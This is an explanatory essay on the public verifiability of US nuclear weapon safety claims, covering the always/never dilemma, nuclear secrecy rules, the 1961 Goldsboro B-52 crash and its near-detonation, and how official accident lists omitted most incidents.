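# Secrecy and the public verifiability of nuclear weapon safety claims

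## What nuclear weapon safety requires and why the evidence is secret

Nuclear weapon safety means keeping a weapon from exploding by accident or scattering radioactive material while people store it, move it or stand ready to use it. In the United States it is one part of what officials call surety, which also includes guarding weapons against theft and controlling who can fire them. American officials have maintained since the 1950s that an accidental nuclear explosion is next to impossible, and so far none has happened. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an expert panel's report for the House Armed Services Committee, found no accident that had led to a nuclear yield, meaning an explosion powered by the nuclear material itself.

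A safety claim is a statement that a weapon will not cause a specified harm, or will do so only with some stated low probability. Most of the drawings, test results and accident reports that would show how unlikely the harm is are secret. Legislators, weapon engineers and at least one president have lacked access to that evidence, as has the general public. People who live under the flight path of a bomber have usually had to take safety claims on trust.

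### Always and never

Designers must make a nuclear weapon that always detonates on its target when the president has authorized it and never detonates anywhere else or for any other reason, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, called its documentary on the subject *Always/Never*. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan credits Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma". Sagan himself thinks the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

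A simplified calculation shows why safety and reliability conflict. Suppose a firing circuit has one switch, which fails to close when it should one time in a thousand and closes when it shouldn't equally often. If a second, identical switch is added in series, current has to pass through both. Provided the two fail independently, both will close by accident only one time in a million. But either one can now stop the weapon from working, so the rate of duds roughly doubles, to two in a thousand. If the switches are instead wired in parallel, so that either can carry the current, the rate of duds falls to one in a million, but the rate of accidents roughly doubles, to two in a thousand.

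Early designers cared most about preventing duds. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired Sandia safety engineer, recounts that Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one dud in fifty thousand uses because the country had enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction) for only a few bombs. To meet that goal, the designers duplicated components, including clock timers from household ovens. When fissile material became more plentiful in the early 1950s, a committee relaxed the goal to one dud in a hundred.

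No design fully removes the conflict between preventing accidental explosions and allowing intended ones. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, point out that a perfect barrier around the critical parts would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless, since some energy has to get in to set it off. In the late 1950s, a physicist at what is now the Lawrence Livermore laboratory hurriedly designed a mechanical safety device driven by a spring-wound motor. In the oxygen-free interior of the weapon, its sliding metal surfaces came to need more force to move than the spring could supply, so a device meant to prevent an accidental explosion could have prevented an intended one. Stevens adds that the refit was costly and that the Navy resented it for some time.

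Safer warheads can also be heavier and more expensive. Insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off in a fire or a crash, has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a warhead that uses it is heavier for the same yield. In 1983, the designers of the W88 warhead for the Trident II missile chose not to use it. Pentagon policy at the time was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and the panel for the House Armed Services Committee judged that Cold War programs had in practice put the military requirements first.

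Around 1954, the Sandia engineer Delfred Olson was having trouble with a safety switch, and a vice president told him that a delay was unacceptable. Stevens takes this to mean that management would trade some safety for the schedule, although Olson's team fixed the fault in time. Stevens tells such stories from the engineers' side, and managers might have remembered this one differently. He also describes a working philosophy in which nobody should earn credit for making a design safer once it reached the agreed threshold of acceptable risk, and rival designs should then compete on cost, size and weight. This account is harder to attribute to grievance because he endorses the philosophy. Under that approach, a weapon's safety depends on whether it actually met the threshold.

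### From separable cores to sealed pits

This question hardly arose in peacetime with the first American bombs, because crews kept the fissile core in a capsule apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it only for a strike. In the Mark 4 bomb of 1949, they inserted it in the bomb bay after takeoff, a task that took about half an hour. Stevens describes the resulting control as "absolute, not probabilistic". He allows an exception for deliberate misuse, but even then the military would first have had to obtain the capsule from its civilian custodian. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear material was not in the bomb.

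Anyone who could look into the bomb and see that it had no core could also verify that it was safe, without knowing anything about probabilities or circuits. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1987 review by the Sandia engineer R. N. Brodie, who wrote that keeping the core separate had made weapons safe in a "visible and almost absolute manner".

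Fear of a surprise attack ended this arrangement, since crews might not have half an hour to spare. Its replacement, the sealed-pit weapon, also used scarce fissile material more efficiently. The factory builds the fissile core, or pit, permanently into the surrounding shell of explosives, so the weapon is always fully assembled. Production of the first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for an Air Force air-defense missile, began around the turn of 1957, and sealed-pit bombs reached the bomber force soon afterwards.

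Thermal batteries arrived at the same time. Older batteries needed charging and lasted less than a month, and crews installed them only when preparing a weapon for a mission. A thermal battery was inert until an electrical pulse activated it, and could sit inside a weapon indefinitely. Engineers called the new weapons "wooden bombs" because in principle they needed no more care than a piece of wood. Weapons now contained both their core and their power source in peacetime, when earlier weapons had contained neither.

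The only remaining barrier between a stored weapon and an explosion was a chain of switches and power sources. In a bomb, leaving the aircraft started the first power source. Further switches responded to the conditions of a fall or to the passing of time, and each had to operate before the next stage could draw current. The firing signal then reached the detonators. A crew member in the cockpit controlled one link, the ready/safe switch, which was meant to keep the chain broken unless somebody intended to use the weapon. The weakness of the other links was that a crash could resemble a deliberate release. A bomb that tumbled out of a disintegrating aircraft, as happened near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, fell just as a bomb released on purpose would.

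Weapon engineers understood early that safety was no longer certain, only probable. A secret Sandia study from February 1959, which the National Security Archive also obtained, described safety as a matter of "playing percentages" in which designers had to give up some safety to have useful weapons at all.

### Two different accidents

In an implosion weapon, the usual kind, the explosives must go off at many points almost simultaneously to squeeze the pit evenly. A fire or a bullet would more probably set them off at one point, squeezing the pit unevenly. A design is called one-point safe if this produces almost no nuclear explosion. The current definition of one-point safety, in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), allows at most one chance in a million that a detonation starting at one point will produce a nuclear yield above the equivalent of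 four pounds of TNT.

The definition of one-point safety assumes that an accident will set off the explosives at only one point. Stevens reports that specialists agreed among themselves to disregard ignition at two points as too improbable. They may well have been right, but an outsider would want to see the argument. Some American designs failed the one-point test and ran a real risk of a nuclear yield from a single accidental ignition, according to *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013). One-point safety also doesn't help if the weapon's own firing circuit sends its signal, because the explosives then go off as the designer intended.

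The second kind of accident involves no nuclear explosion. If the chemical explosives around a plutonium pit detonate, they turn the plutonium into a fine oxide dust that can cause cancer if inhaled. In early 1958 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a crash could scatter plutonium well beyond the reach of the blast and might force an evacuation and a clean-up. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 confirmed his warning.

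Official standards have set numerical limits for accidental nuclear detonation since 1968. For plutonium dispersal, however, the panel for the House Armed Services Committee found no numerical standard in 1990, and the Department of Energy order of August 2026 still calls only for design features that reduce it. An official who says after a crash that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion may therefore be telling the truth without telling people nearby whether plutonium was released.

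### Who was responsible for what

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress broke up the commission in the 1970s, and its weapons work passed through a short-lived successor to the Department of Energy, where the National Nuclear Security Administration now runs it. Three laboratories do the technical work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia handles the systems that arm, fuze and fire the weapon and keep it safe. Plummer and Greenwood, both Sandia engineers, write that the main reason for keeping the laboratories outside the Pentagon is to give safety the same priority as wartime performance.

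The armed services set the military requirements and hold the weapons for most of their lives. The commission's custodian could physically keep cores from the military while they were separate from the weapons, but once the cores were sealed inside, whoever held a weapon also held its core.

Sandia and the services shared responsibility for safety equipment. Sandia designed the control box that bomber crews used to arm their bombs, but the services had to approve, buy and install it. In the late 1950s Sandia's engineers concluded that the existing box made arming too easy, because it took only two simple switching operations, and they designed a better one. Stevens records a standoff in which the services declined to pay for the change, although Strategic Air Command's bombers began to receive the new box in 1958.

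Even engineers with security clearances had trouble getting information about accidents involving the weapons they worked on. When Carl Carlson of Sandia set out in the late 1950s to learn from past accidents, he found little data, no deep understanding of what had happened, and no suitable channel through which Sandia's engineers would hear about the next one.

Congress oversaw the commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a small and unusually powerful group of legislators from both houses. The law required the commission to keep the committee fully informed, but members could not repeat what they learned in secret briefings to their colleagues or voters. After Congress abolished the committee in 1977, oversight of the weapons fell largely to the armed services committees.

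### How the secrecy works

The 1946 Act created a category called Restricted Data, and information in it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government removes it from the category. Most other government secrets become secret because an official decides to classify them. In its present form, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to generate energy. Although Congress had taken control of the bomb away from the Army, the Act continued the "comprehensive, rigid controls" of the wartime Manhattan Project, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system. The government pamphlet *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information* explains that the Act also gave the commission sole authority over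 the category.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 added a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* defines it as information that the energy and defense departments have jointly judged to relate mainly to the military use of weapons. Because the two departments share responsibility for it, neither can release it alone.

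A security clearance shows that the government trusts a person, but it does not give them access to all of this information. They must also show a need to know, which is a reason in their own work to see a particular piece of information. This rule limits the damage one spy can do, but it also means that someone with every clearance may never see the document that would have alarmed them.

Secrecy also caused problems inside the weapons program. The electrical detonators used in American weapons stayed classified for many years, and Stevens thinks this somewhat impeded wider understanding of how electrical safety worked. He wrote his history for wide circulation among government specialists, but Sandia restricted it, so he prepared a shortened version. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which had requested the history in 2014, the Department of Energy raised the classification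 of the shortened version to secret. The copy the department eventually released lacks much of the section on Goldsboro.

Under a separate policy, American officials will neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons are present at a given base or aboard a given ship or aircraft. They have to give this answer even where there are no weapons, because if they denied the presence of weapons whenever they truthfully could, a refusal to answer would amount to confirmation. The policy makes it harder for enemies to choose targets and for thieves to find weapons, and it has spared allied governments some awkward debates. After a crash, it also keeps people nearby from learning whether nuclear weapons were aboard, which is the first thing they would want to know. Pentagon rules came to allow exceptions when public safety requires them or when they would calm widespread alarm, but the decision rests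 with the same officials who have to explain the accident.

### Three questions to put to a safety claim

An outsider can ask exactly what such an assurance claims, what evidence supports it, and who can check it. A briefing that President Eisenhower received in August 1958 is a good test case. The briefing officer told him that, with proper safety controls, the probability of an inadvertent nuclear detonation of a sealed-pit weapon "approaches zero".

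The claim was narrower than it sounded, because it covered only nuclear detonation, not the scattered plutonium that Strauss had raised earlier in the year, and it depended on the controls being proper. Official wording can still overstate safety, though it is now more candid about this. The Department of Energy tells its staff to "prevent" unintended detonations but notes that the word implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed".

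The Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk negligible that spring, citing various safety controls and four separate mechanisms that all had to operate before a weapon could detonate. The four mechanisms are reassuring only if one accident can't defeat several of them together. The released copies of these papers still have some of the safety arrangements blacked out.

Hardly anyone could check the safety claims. The National Security Archive concludes that neither Eisenhower nor his senior military adviser knew the new sealed-pit design was entering the arsenal when they spoke optimistically about weapon safety to the British prime minister, shortly before these events. Three decades later, the panel for the House Armed Services Committee did have the access to check. It published the safety standards in full but put its answer on whether the deployed weapons met them in a separate, classified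 section.

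## The 1961 Goldsboro crash and what each audience was told

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up in the air about twelve miles north of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, or 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb (Hancock 2021, *Brush with Catastrophe*, National Archives blog). Neither exploded, but one went through nearly every step that leads to a nuclear explosion as it fell, and a single switch inside the bomb kept it from firing.

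Engineers at Sandia worked out the switch's role within weeks. A physicist published a garbled version the following year, but the official public account left out the switch, and the government did not release documents confirming its role until decades later.

### How a Mark 39 was meant to fire

Before dropping a Mark 39 in wartime, the crew would have had to pull out its safing pins, which held a set of arming rods in place, using a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. They would also have had to arm the bomb electrically, which took two people. One operated the T-380 readiness switch, which let the other use the T-249, the cockpit control box. The box sent a 28-volt signal by wire to the ready/safe switch inside the bomb, turning the switch from "safe" to "arm".

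Once the crew released the bomb, the rest happened automatically:

1. As the bomb dropped away, the arming rods pulled out and triggered a generator, which gave a single pulse of electricity.
2. The pulse fired a low-voltage battery and started a 42-second timer. A parachute opened to slow the fall and give the bomber time to escape.
3. When the bomb had fallen far enough, a switch sensitive to air pressure closed and passed current to the ready/safe switch. If the ready/safe switch was at "arm", the current went on to turn a high-voltage safing switch, which connected the firing unit to a high-voltage battery.
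4. When the timer ran out, the high-voltage battery fired and charged the firing unit.
5. The impact with the ground crushed a sensor in the nose, and the firing unit sent its charge to the detonators.

Apart from the release itself, only the pins and the ready/safe switch depended on anybody's decision.

### What happened to each bomb

The bomber was on airborne alert, which meant flying with live weapons so that a surprise attack could not catch it on the ground. While it was refueling over the Atlantic, the tanker crew saw fuel leaking from its right wing. H. D. Bickelman, an engineer Sandia sent to the crash site, wrote in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) that the aircraft had lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot was at about 10,000 feet, checking that he could control the aircraft well enough to land, when he lost control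 and ordered everyone out. Five of the eight men aboard survived. They reported that both bombs were still in the aircraft when they left it, with all the switches at "safe".

The rules for these flights required a sealed lock on the bomb racks, seals holding both cockpit controls at "safe", and safing pins in the arming rods. One of the bombs apparently left the aircraft still attached to its rack, so the lock did not help. Searchers found the rack with a large piece of the bomber hanging from it.

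The pins failed on both bombs. On the bomb that came down by parachute, Bickelman saw that the pin holes were undamaged, so the pins must have slid out lengthwise, much as if the crew had pulled them. He concluded that the lanyard, whose other end was fixed in the pilots' compartment, had pulled them out as the aircraft broke apart.

Official reports number the bombs 1 and 2. The parachute bomb, number 1, fell from about 9,000 feet and completed every step that did not depend on the ready/safe switch. It landed upright in sandy clay with its nose 18 inches deep and its parachute draped over the trees.

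The free-fall bomb, number 2, left the aircraft at a much lower altitude. Its timer ran for only 12 to 15 seconds, so Bickelman estimated that its arming rods had come out at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. (Ignoring air resistance, an object falls about 2,300 feet in 12 seconds.) The mechanism for opening the parachute worked, but the parachute stayed packed, and he could not explain why. The bomb hit the ground before the timer finished, so the high-voltage battery never fired. Without it, the firing unit could not charge, whatever the position of the ready/safe switch.

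The table below combines Bickelman's findings with details that Hansen, in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, took from other official papers.

| Component | Parachute bomb (no. 1) | Free-fall bomb (no. 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Stayed packed |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
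| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12–15 seconds |
| Ready/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", switch broken inside |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| High-voltage safing switch | Did not operate | Destroyed by the impact |
| Firing unit | Not charged | Not charged |
| Impact sensor in the nose | Crushed | Crushed |

The free-fall bomb's ready/safe switch alarmed the recovery team. Jack ReVelle, a bomb disposal officer, recalled his sergeant telling him that they had found the switch and it was on "arm". The Atomic Energy Commission's observer wrote that he and his colleagues wondered why the bomb had been a dud. Engineers who examined the switch found severe damage inside. The impact had turned the indicator and torn the rotating parts loose, and Bickelman reported that the contacts had apparently never moved to "arm".

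The National Security Archive took this as a warning that a crash could operate the mechanism that had protected the parachute bomb. That reading goes somewhat beyond the laboratory evidence, because the blow that turned the indicator also broke the circuit.

### The switch in the cockpit and the switch in the bomb

The switch that interrupted the parachute bomb's firing sequence was inside the bomb. Several accounts misidentify it as the T-249, which was the control box in the aircraft. The National Security Archive made this error in 2014 and again in 2022, when it posted fuller documents.

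Bickelman distinguished between the two. The T-249 was in the navigator's compartment, which burned badly, and searchers recovered only pieces of it. The pieces did not show how it had been set, so he inferred from the state of the bombs that it had been at "safe". The confusion may have started with another official report of February 1961. Trench Art's *Too Damn Close* quotes a passage in which the commission's Albuquerque office found that the components had behaved as they would in a bomb released "with the T-249 in the safe condition". That is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the T-249 had stopped the bomb from detonating.

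A cockpit control set to "safe" shows only that nobody has sent the arming signal. It gives no protection if current reaches the bomb's switch some other way. Brodie, the Sandia engineer who reviewed the safety program in 1987, pointed out that any 28-volt direct-current source could turn the switch. He asked how anyone could argue that 28 volts would never reach a wire that might be tens of feet long in a severe accident.

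Such switches had already turned by accident. In a Sandia National Laboratories film that Wellerstein transcribed in part, the engineer Charlie Burks says there had been "some 30-some incidents" in which a ready/safe switch operated inadvertently. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* also refers to "many prearming incidents" with switches of this type. Sandia cited these incidents as a reason to design newer bombs to arm only on a unique signal that ordinary power sources could not imitate.

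Burks does not say how many switches were in service or what caused the incidents, so nobody can turn his figure of thirty incidents into a probability for Goldsboro. Some may have been handling mistakes on the ground. But thirty is far too many to treat the switch as practically infallible.

Another crash seven weeks later suggested that stray current could also bypass a switch. On 14 March 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 bombs crashed near Yuba City, California. Each bomb had an improved ready/safe switch that, when set to "safe", was supposed to keep even the low-voltage battery from firing, but in one bomb the battery fired anyway. The Defense Atomic Support Agency thought that a short circuit in a cable had probably carried the generator's pulse past the switch. The bomb was still several steps from detonating, but engineers had added the new switch to stop the sequence at this point.

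### Did the safety system work?

Stevens gives both views of Goldsboro in the same film, explaining that some people could say "the bomb worked exactly like designed" and others could say that every switch but one had operated.

In 1961, Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, and he called the ready/safe switch the "primary" safing device. His view has considerable merit, because the timer, the pressure switch and the batteries were there to fire the bomb at the right moment, and calling them failed safeguards exaggerates what went wrong. Different views of which parts count as safeguards may also explain why the published tallies vary. Hancock gives both five steps out of six and six out of seven, while Hansen counts three safety devices out of four.

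The problem with this defense is that the pins meant to stop the sequence from starting failed on both bombs. In Sandia's more detailed report that February, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland concluded that lanyard-operated pins were unreliable in this kind of accident.

The remedy was an improved switch, which would also have made the pins unnecessary. Officials had approved the switch in January 1960, but these two bombs still lacked it a year later. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about the lanyards in February 1959, although he wanted an arrangement that suited operations better. After the crash, the military withdrew the remaining unmodified bombs from deployment until they had the new switch, which suggests that the old arrangement had not been good enough.

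Goldsboro also raises the question of whether the four separate mechanisms that the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited in 1958 would fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each mechanism has one chance in a thousand of operating by accident. If they fail independently, the chance that all four operate is one in a trillion. But if a crash is certain to operate three of them, the chance of a detonation in that crash is one in a thousand. Hansen's four devices may not be the four that the Joint Chiefs meant, but the break-up of one aircraft defeated three of Hansen's.

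The claim that one switch prevented a nuclear explosion holds up. The parachute bomb's high-voltage battery had fired and its impact sensor had been crushed, so it lacked only the connection that the ready/safe switch controlled. Brodie wrote that if the switch had operated inadvertently before the break-up, "a nuclear detonation would have resulted". How likely the switch was to fail in such a crash remains unknown, so calling the outcome either luck or good design involves guessing at that probability.

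### What the public and Congress heard in 1961

According to Bickelman, the Air Force immediately issued press releases disclosing that the aircraft had carried two nuclear weapons, and the news reached that Tuesday's evening newspapers. The papers also carried a statement that both weapons were safe and that there was no radiological hazard. A wire-service report called the weapons "unarmed". Bickelman admired how the Air Force had handled the press, and he noted that the local papers dropped the subject after some human-interest stories on the second day.

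By then nobody had examined the free-fall bomb. The recovery team did not confirm its location until late on Friday and had no components to inspect until Saturday morning. People at the site had at first assumed that its explosives had gone off, because it left a crater nine feet across. The statement that both weapons were safe turned out to be roughly right, but it cannot have been based on an inspection of both.

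Congress received a more alarming account. On the day of the crash, Herbert Loper, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, wrote to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Hansen found from the letters that Loper told Anderson the free-fall bomb had suffered a one-point detonation, then corrected himself two days later.

The engineers' findings then went to a small group of people. Bickelman and the commission's observer briefed Loper and the commission's military staff in Washington. Sandia made 21 numbered copies of Bickelman's report, for the laboratories, the commission and military offices. On 27 March the commission's general manager sent the de Montmollin and Hoagland analysis to the Joint Committee's executive director. Within nine weeks of the crash, the committee's staff had a document explaining how close the parachute bomb had come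 to detonating, but secrecy rules kept them from passing it on.

### A true rumor with wrong numbers

The public learned of the near miss in 1962 from *Kill and Overkill*, a book by the physicist Ralph Lapp. He described a single 24-megaton bomb on which five of six safety devices had failed. There were two bombs, each with less than a sixth of that yield, but Lapp was right that one switch had prevented an explosion. The government kept the bomb's model secret for years, so readers had no good way to tell which of his claims were correct.

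At a meeting with State Department officials in January 1963, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without a fresh order from the president, partly because of the danger of accidents. According to notes that Wellerstein reproduces, he said that in crashes in North Carolina and Texas, "the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

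These are a note-taker's words, and McNamara may have been imprecise about the details. The Texas accident was probably the 1958 crash of a B-47 carrying a Mark 39, and nothing in its public summary suggests that the bomb's firing circuit came close to working. But the remark about wires describes fairly well how stray current could have armed the switch at Goldsboro.

Lapp's version was still circulating in October 1969, when Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote a memo to correct it. He called it "Goldsboro Revisited", with the alternative title "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". Jones corrected Lapp's figure for the yield and wrote that there were four safety devices, not six. According to Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, he found that two of the four gave no protection in the air and that a third failed during the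 fall.

In his words, only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" remained. He thought it credible that a mid-air break-up could cause a short circuit to the arming wire, and that the bomb could then have produced a nuclear explosion. He concluded that the Mark 39 Mod 2 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert.

Jones had set out to correct an outsider's exaggerations but confirmed the outsider's main point. His verdict was also much harsher than the one Bickelman had reached at the same laboratory in 1961. It came too late to affect the flights, because the Pentagon had ended airborne alert in 1968, and the memo stayed secret for 44 years. In 1983, however, McNamara said publicly that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps needed for detonation, according to KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*.

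### The official summary and the secret review

In 1981 the government published its own account in the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. The Goldsboro entry reports the wing failure and the deaths, and states that "No explosion occurred". It adds that excavation failed to recover a part containing uranium and that there is no hazard in the area. It does not mention the pins, the batteries, the timer or the ready/safe switch.

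Nothing in the entry is clearly false. A reader would probably find it reassuring that one bomb's parachute opened and that the bomb suffered little damage. But an engineer who knew the firing sequence would have recognized the open parachute as a sign that the sequence had begun. The Department of Defense wrote of the Yuba City crash that "Safety devices worked as designed", although one bomb's battery had fired despite the new switch.

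Brodie's secret 1987 review was franker about the danger than the public summary, but it wrongly said that the free-fall bomb's high explosive had detonated on impact. The public summary is right on this point. Bickelman wrote that the position of the recovered parts showed no one-point detonation had occurred. According to Hansen, the diggers also brought up pieces of unexploded high explosive and found the pit intact.

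The size of the crater is also consistent with the explosives not having detonated. In the 1958 Texas crash, the bomb's explosives went off and left a hole 35 feet across, about four times as wide as the one near Goldsboro. Brodie may simply have repeated the assumption that people at the site made in the first days. He also writes that the break-up pulled the pin from only one bomb, but the 1961 investigators found the arming rods out of both. Sandia, where he worked, had written the reports that contained the correct information.

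Strategic Air Command's official history from 1988 described its alert operations as free of incidents until 1966. The political scientist Scott Sagan uses this as an example of accidents disappearing from the command's institutional memory.

### The documents come out

In October 2000, Hansen sent his account of the accident to a website about the crash. He listed which components had operated on each bomb and explained that the ready/safe switch had stopped the sequence on the parachute bomb. He warned readers that his official sources conflicted. He wrote that the bombs fell "without nuclear capsule", which suggests they had no fissile core, but added a note that they were most likely sealed-pit weapons.

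So the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes too far when it says the public first learned in 2013 how close the bombs came to detonating. That September, the *Guardian* published Jones's memo, which Eric Schlosser had obtained while researching his book *Command and Control*. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013), saw nothing new in the coverage. He was nearly right about the sequence of events. But the public could now read the judgment of Sandia's safety supervisor that the bomb had been unfit for its job, which carried more weight than a list of components on a website.

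On 9 June 2014, the National Security Archive posted a heavily redacted copy of the de Montmollin and Hoagland report. The Archive's editor noticed that the free-fall bomb's switch had turned to "armed" and made a new mistake, concluding that this bomb had come closest to detonating. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) preserves the editor's original reading, in which the bomb could have detonated if the shock had not damaged the switch contacts.

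It could not have, because its timer had stopped 12 to 15 seconds into its 42-second run and its high-voltage battery had never fired. Schlosser wrote to the Archive, which on 11 June corrected the text and added a note that the parachute bomb was the truly close call. The Archive kept the headline, which calls the free-fall bomb virtually "armed".

The correction did not reach everybody. The loss of the safing pins had allowed the parachute bomb's firing sequence to start, but WTKR's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014), a local television station's story from 13 June, credited the pins' removal with preventing the bomb from going off.

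In 2021, Government Attic, a website that publishes documents released through information requests, obtained a much fuller copy of the de Montmollin and Hoagland report, along with Bickelman's report. The National Security Archive reposted both in 2022. A stamp on Bickelman's report shows that the Department of Energy confirmed it as unclassified on 30 September 2014, seven years before the public saw it. The released copy still has deletions in the pages on the free-fall bomb.

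## How official accident lists left out most incidents

In 1981 the Department of Defense published summaries of 32 accidents, including the Goldsboro crash, and 32 is still the usual official total. The military also kept a much longer secret record, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), which runs to 225 pages and covers July 1957 to March 1967. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it with a Freedom of Information Act request, and in Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) he says it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents.

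Most of these events were trivial. Forklifts dented containers, and a driver dozed off and overturned a van full of warhead components. But some were more worrying than many of the accidents on the public list. An event reached that list only if somebody reported it and officials put it in the highest category. Even then, officials might withhold the location or nearly every detail.

### From the flight line to the public list

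Schlosser told Drollette that crews rarely wrote down their routine mistakes. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base in 1960 he watched handlers pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 bomb as they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. A weapon designer told Schlosser about technicians at a Florida air base who accidentally charged an atomic bomb's firing unit.

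These are old memories retold by a journalist, but they are plausible because crews did report similar mistakes. In the autumn of 1960, crews unloading Mark 28 bombs twice pulled out arming wires by accident. Schlosser also said in Nextgov's *Q&A* that punishment after an accident tended to fall on the technician, not the leadership, which would have given crews a good reason to keep quiet about mistakes nobody else had seen.

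Once a unit had reported an event, officials had to classify it. The definition that the Pentagon used for its 1981 list covers any unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that results in at least one of the following:

- an accidental or unauthorized launch, firing or use that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation or burning of a weapon or radioactive component
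- radioactive contamination
- the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including jettisoning it from an aircraft
- a public hazard, "actual or implied"

The military's code name for such an accident is Broken Arrow. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a critical commentary on the Pentagon's list, reproduces the Navy's categories from 1978. Two categories ranked below Broken Arrow: Bent Spear, for other significant incidents, and Dull Sword, for all remaining weapon incidents. The Navy used Nucflash for a possible detonation that could start a war with the Soviet Union. Usage varied. The Navy counted a stolen weapon as a Broken Arrow, while Schlosser lists theft and loss separately as Empty Quiver. The Navy's definitions don't specify what makes an incident significant, so classification depended heavily on the judgment of whoever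 filled in the form.

The secret record has only two categories, accidents and incidents, which the Defense Atomic Support Agency numbered separately in quarterly batches. The batches from December 1959 to August 1961 contain 13 accidents and 170 incidents. The agency described 84 of the incidents. It counted the other 86 but left out the descriptions "because of their minor nature and lack of significance", so even a reader with the right clearance could not check that judgment. In the spring of 1961, it did note that in six of these 86, moisture had caused short circuits in Nike Hercules missiles and set off their batteries, although the warheads had stayed electrically isolated.

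Only three of the 13 accidents are on the public list: Goldsboro, Yuba City and a missile fire in New Jersey in June 1960. Most of the other ten would not have alarmed anybody. Three involved training weapons, and in another a leak had left about two gallons of fuel in the bottom of a bomb's case. But in one, a live Mark 27 bomb fell from a ship's elevator, extensively damaging its casing.

The list could also leave out much of the detail about the accidents it included. According to the public summary of the New Jersey fire, contamination was confined to the ground under the weapon and a strip about 100 feet long. The secret record also describes how water from the fire hoses ran into a drainage ditch about 300 feet from the missile's shelter and soaked into the soil. That record contains no contamination reading for the ditch, so the public summary may be right about the contamination,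 but people living nearby would have wanted to know where the water went.

The Pentagon also withheld the location of every accident on foreign soil except Palomares and Thule, citing "diplomatic considerations". One entry describes a bomber that crashed into a weapon store at an "Overseas Base" in July 1956. The Center for Defense Information identified the base as Lakenheath, in eastern England, and quoted a retired general who thought part of the region might have become a desert. He was probably exaggerating, because according to the Pentagon's summary there were no nuclear cores in the bombs or the building.

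### The lists of 1968, 1977 and 1981

The Pentagon published its first list in 1968 as a "Chronology of Nuclear Accident Statements". The Air Force released a longer one in 1977. In September 1980, a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, killing one man and throwing the warhead out of the silo. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the explosion prompted the 1981 list, which included some accidents that had never been public before.

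The list grew from the 26 summaries the Air Force had released in 1977 to 32 in 1981. One addition was the Damascus accident. The other five were a bomb jettisoned from a B-50 in 1950, an explosion at an Atomic Energy Commission store in Texas in 1963, and three accidents at sea, at least two of them involving Navy aircraft. An Air Force list would not be expected to cover the Navy or the commission, but it had also left out the B-50 accident.

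The Pentagon wrote only "Details remain classified" about one of the accidents at sea, which happened in the Atlantic in spring 1968. This accident was probably the loss of the submarine *Scorpion*. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the submarine sank with two nuclear torpedoes and that the Navy declassified some aspects of the loss in 1993.

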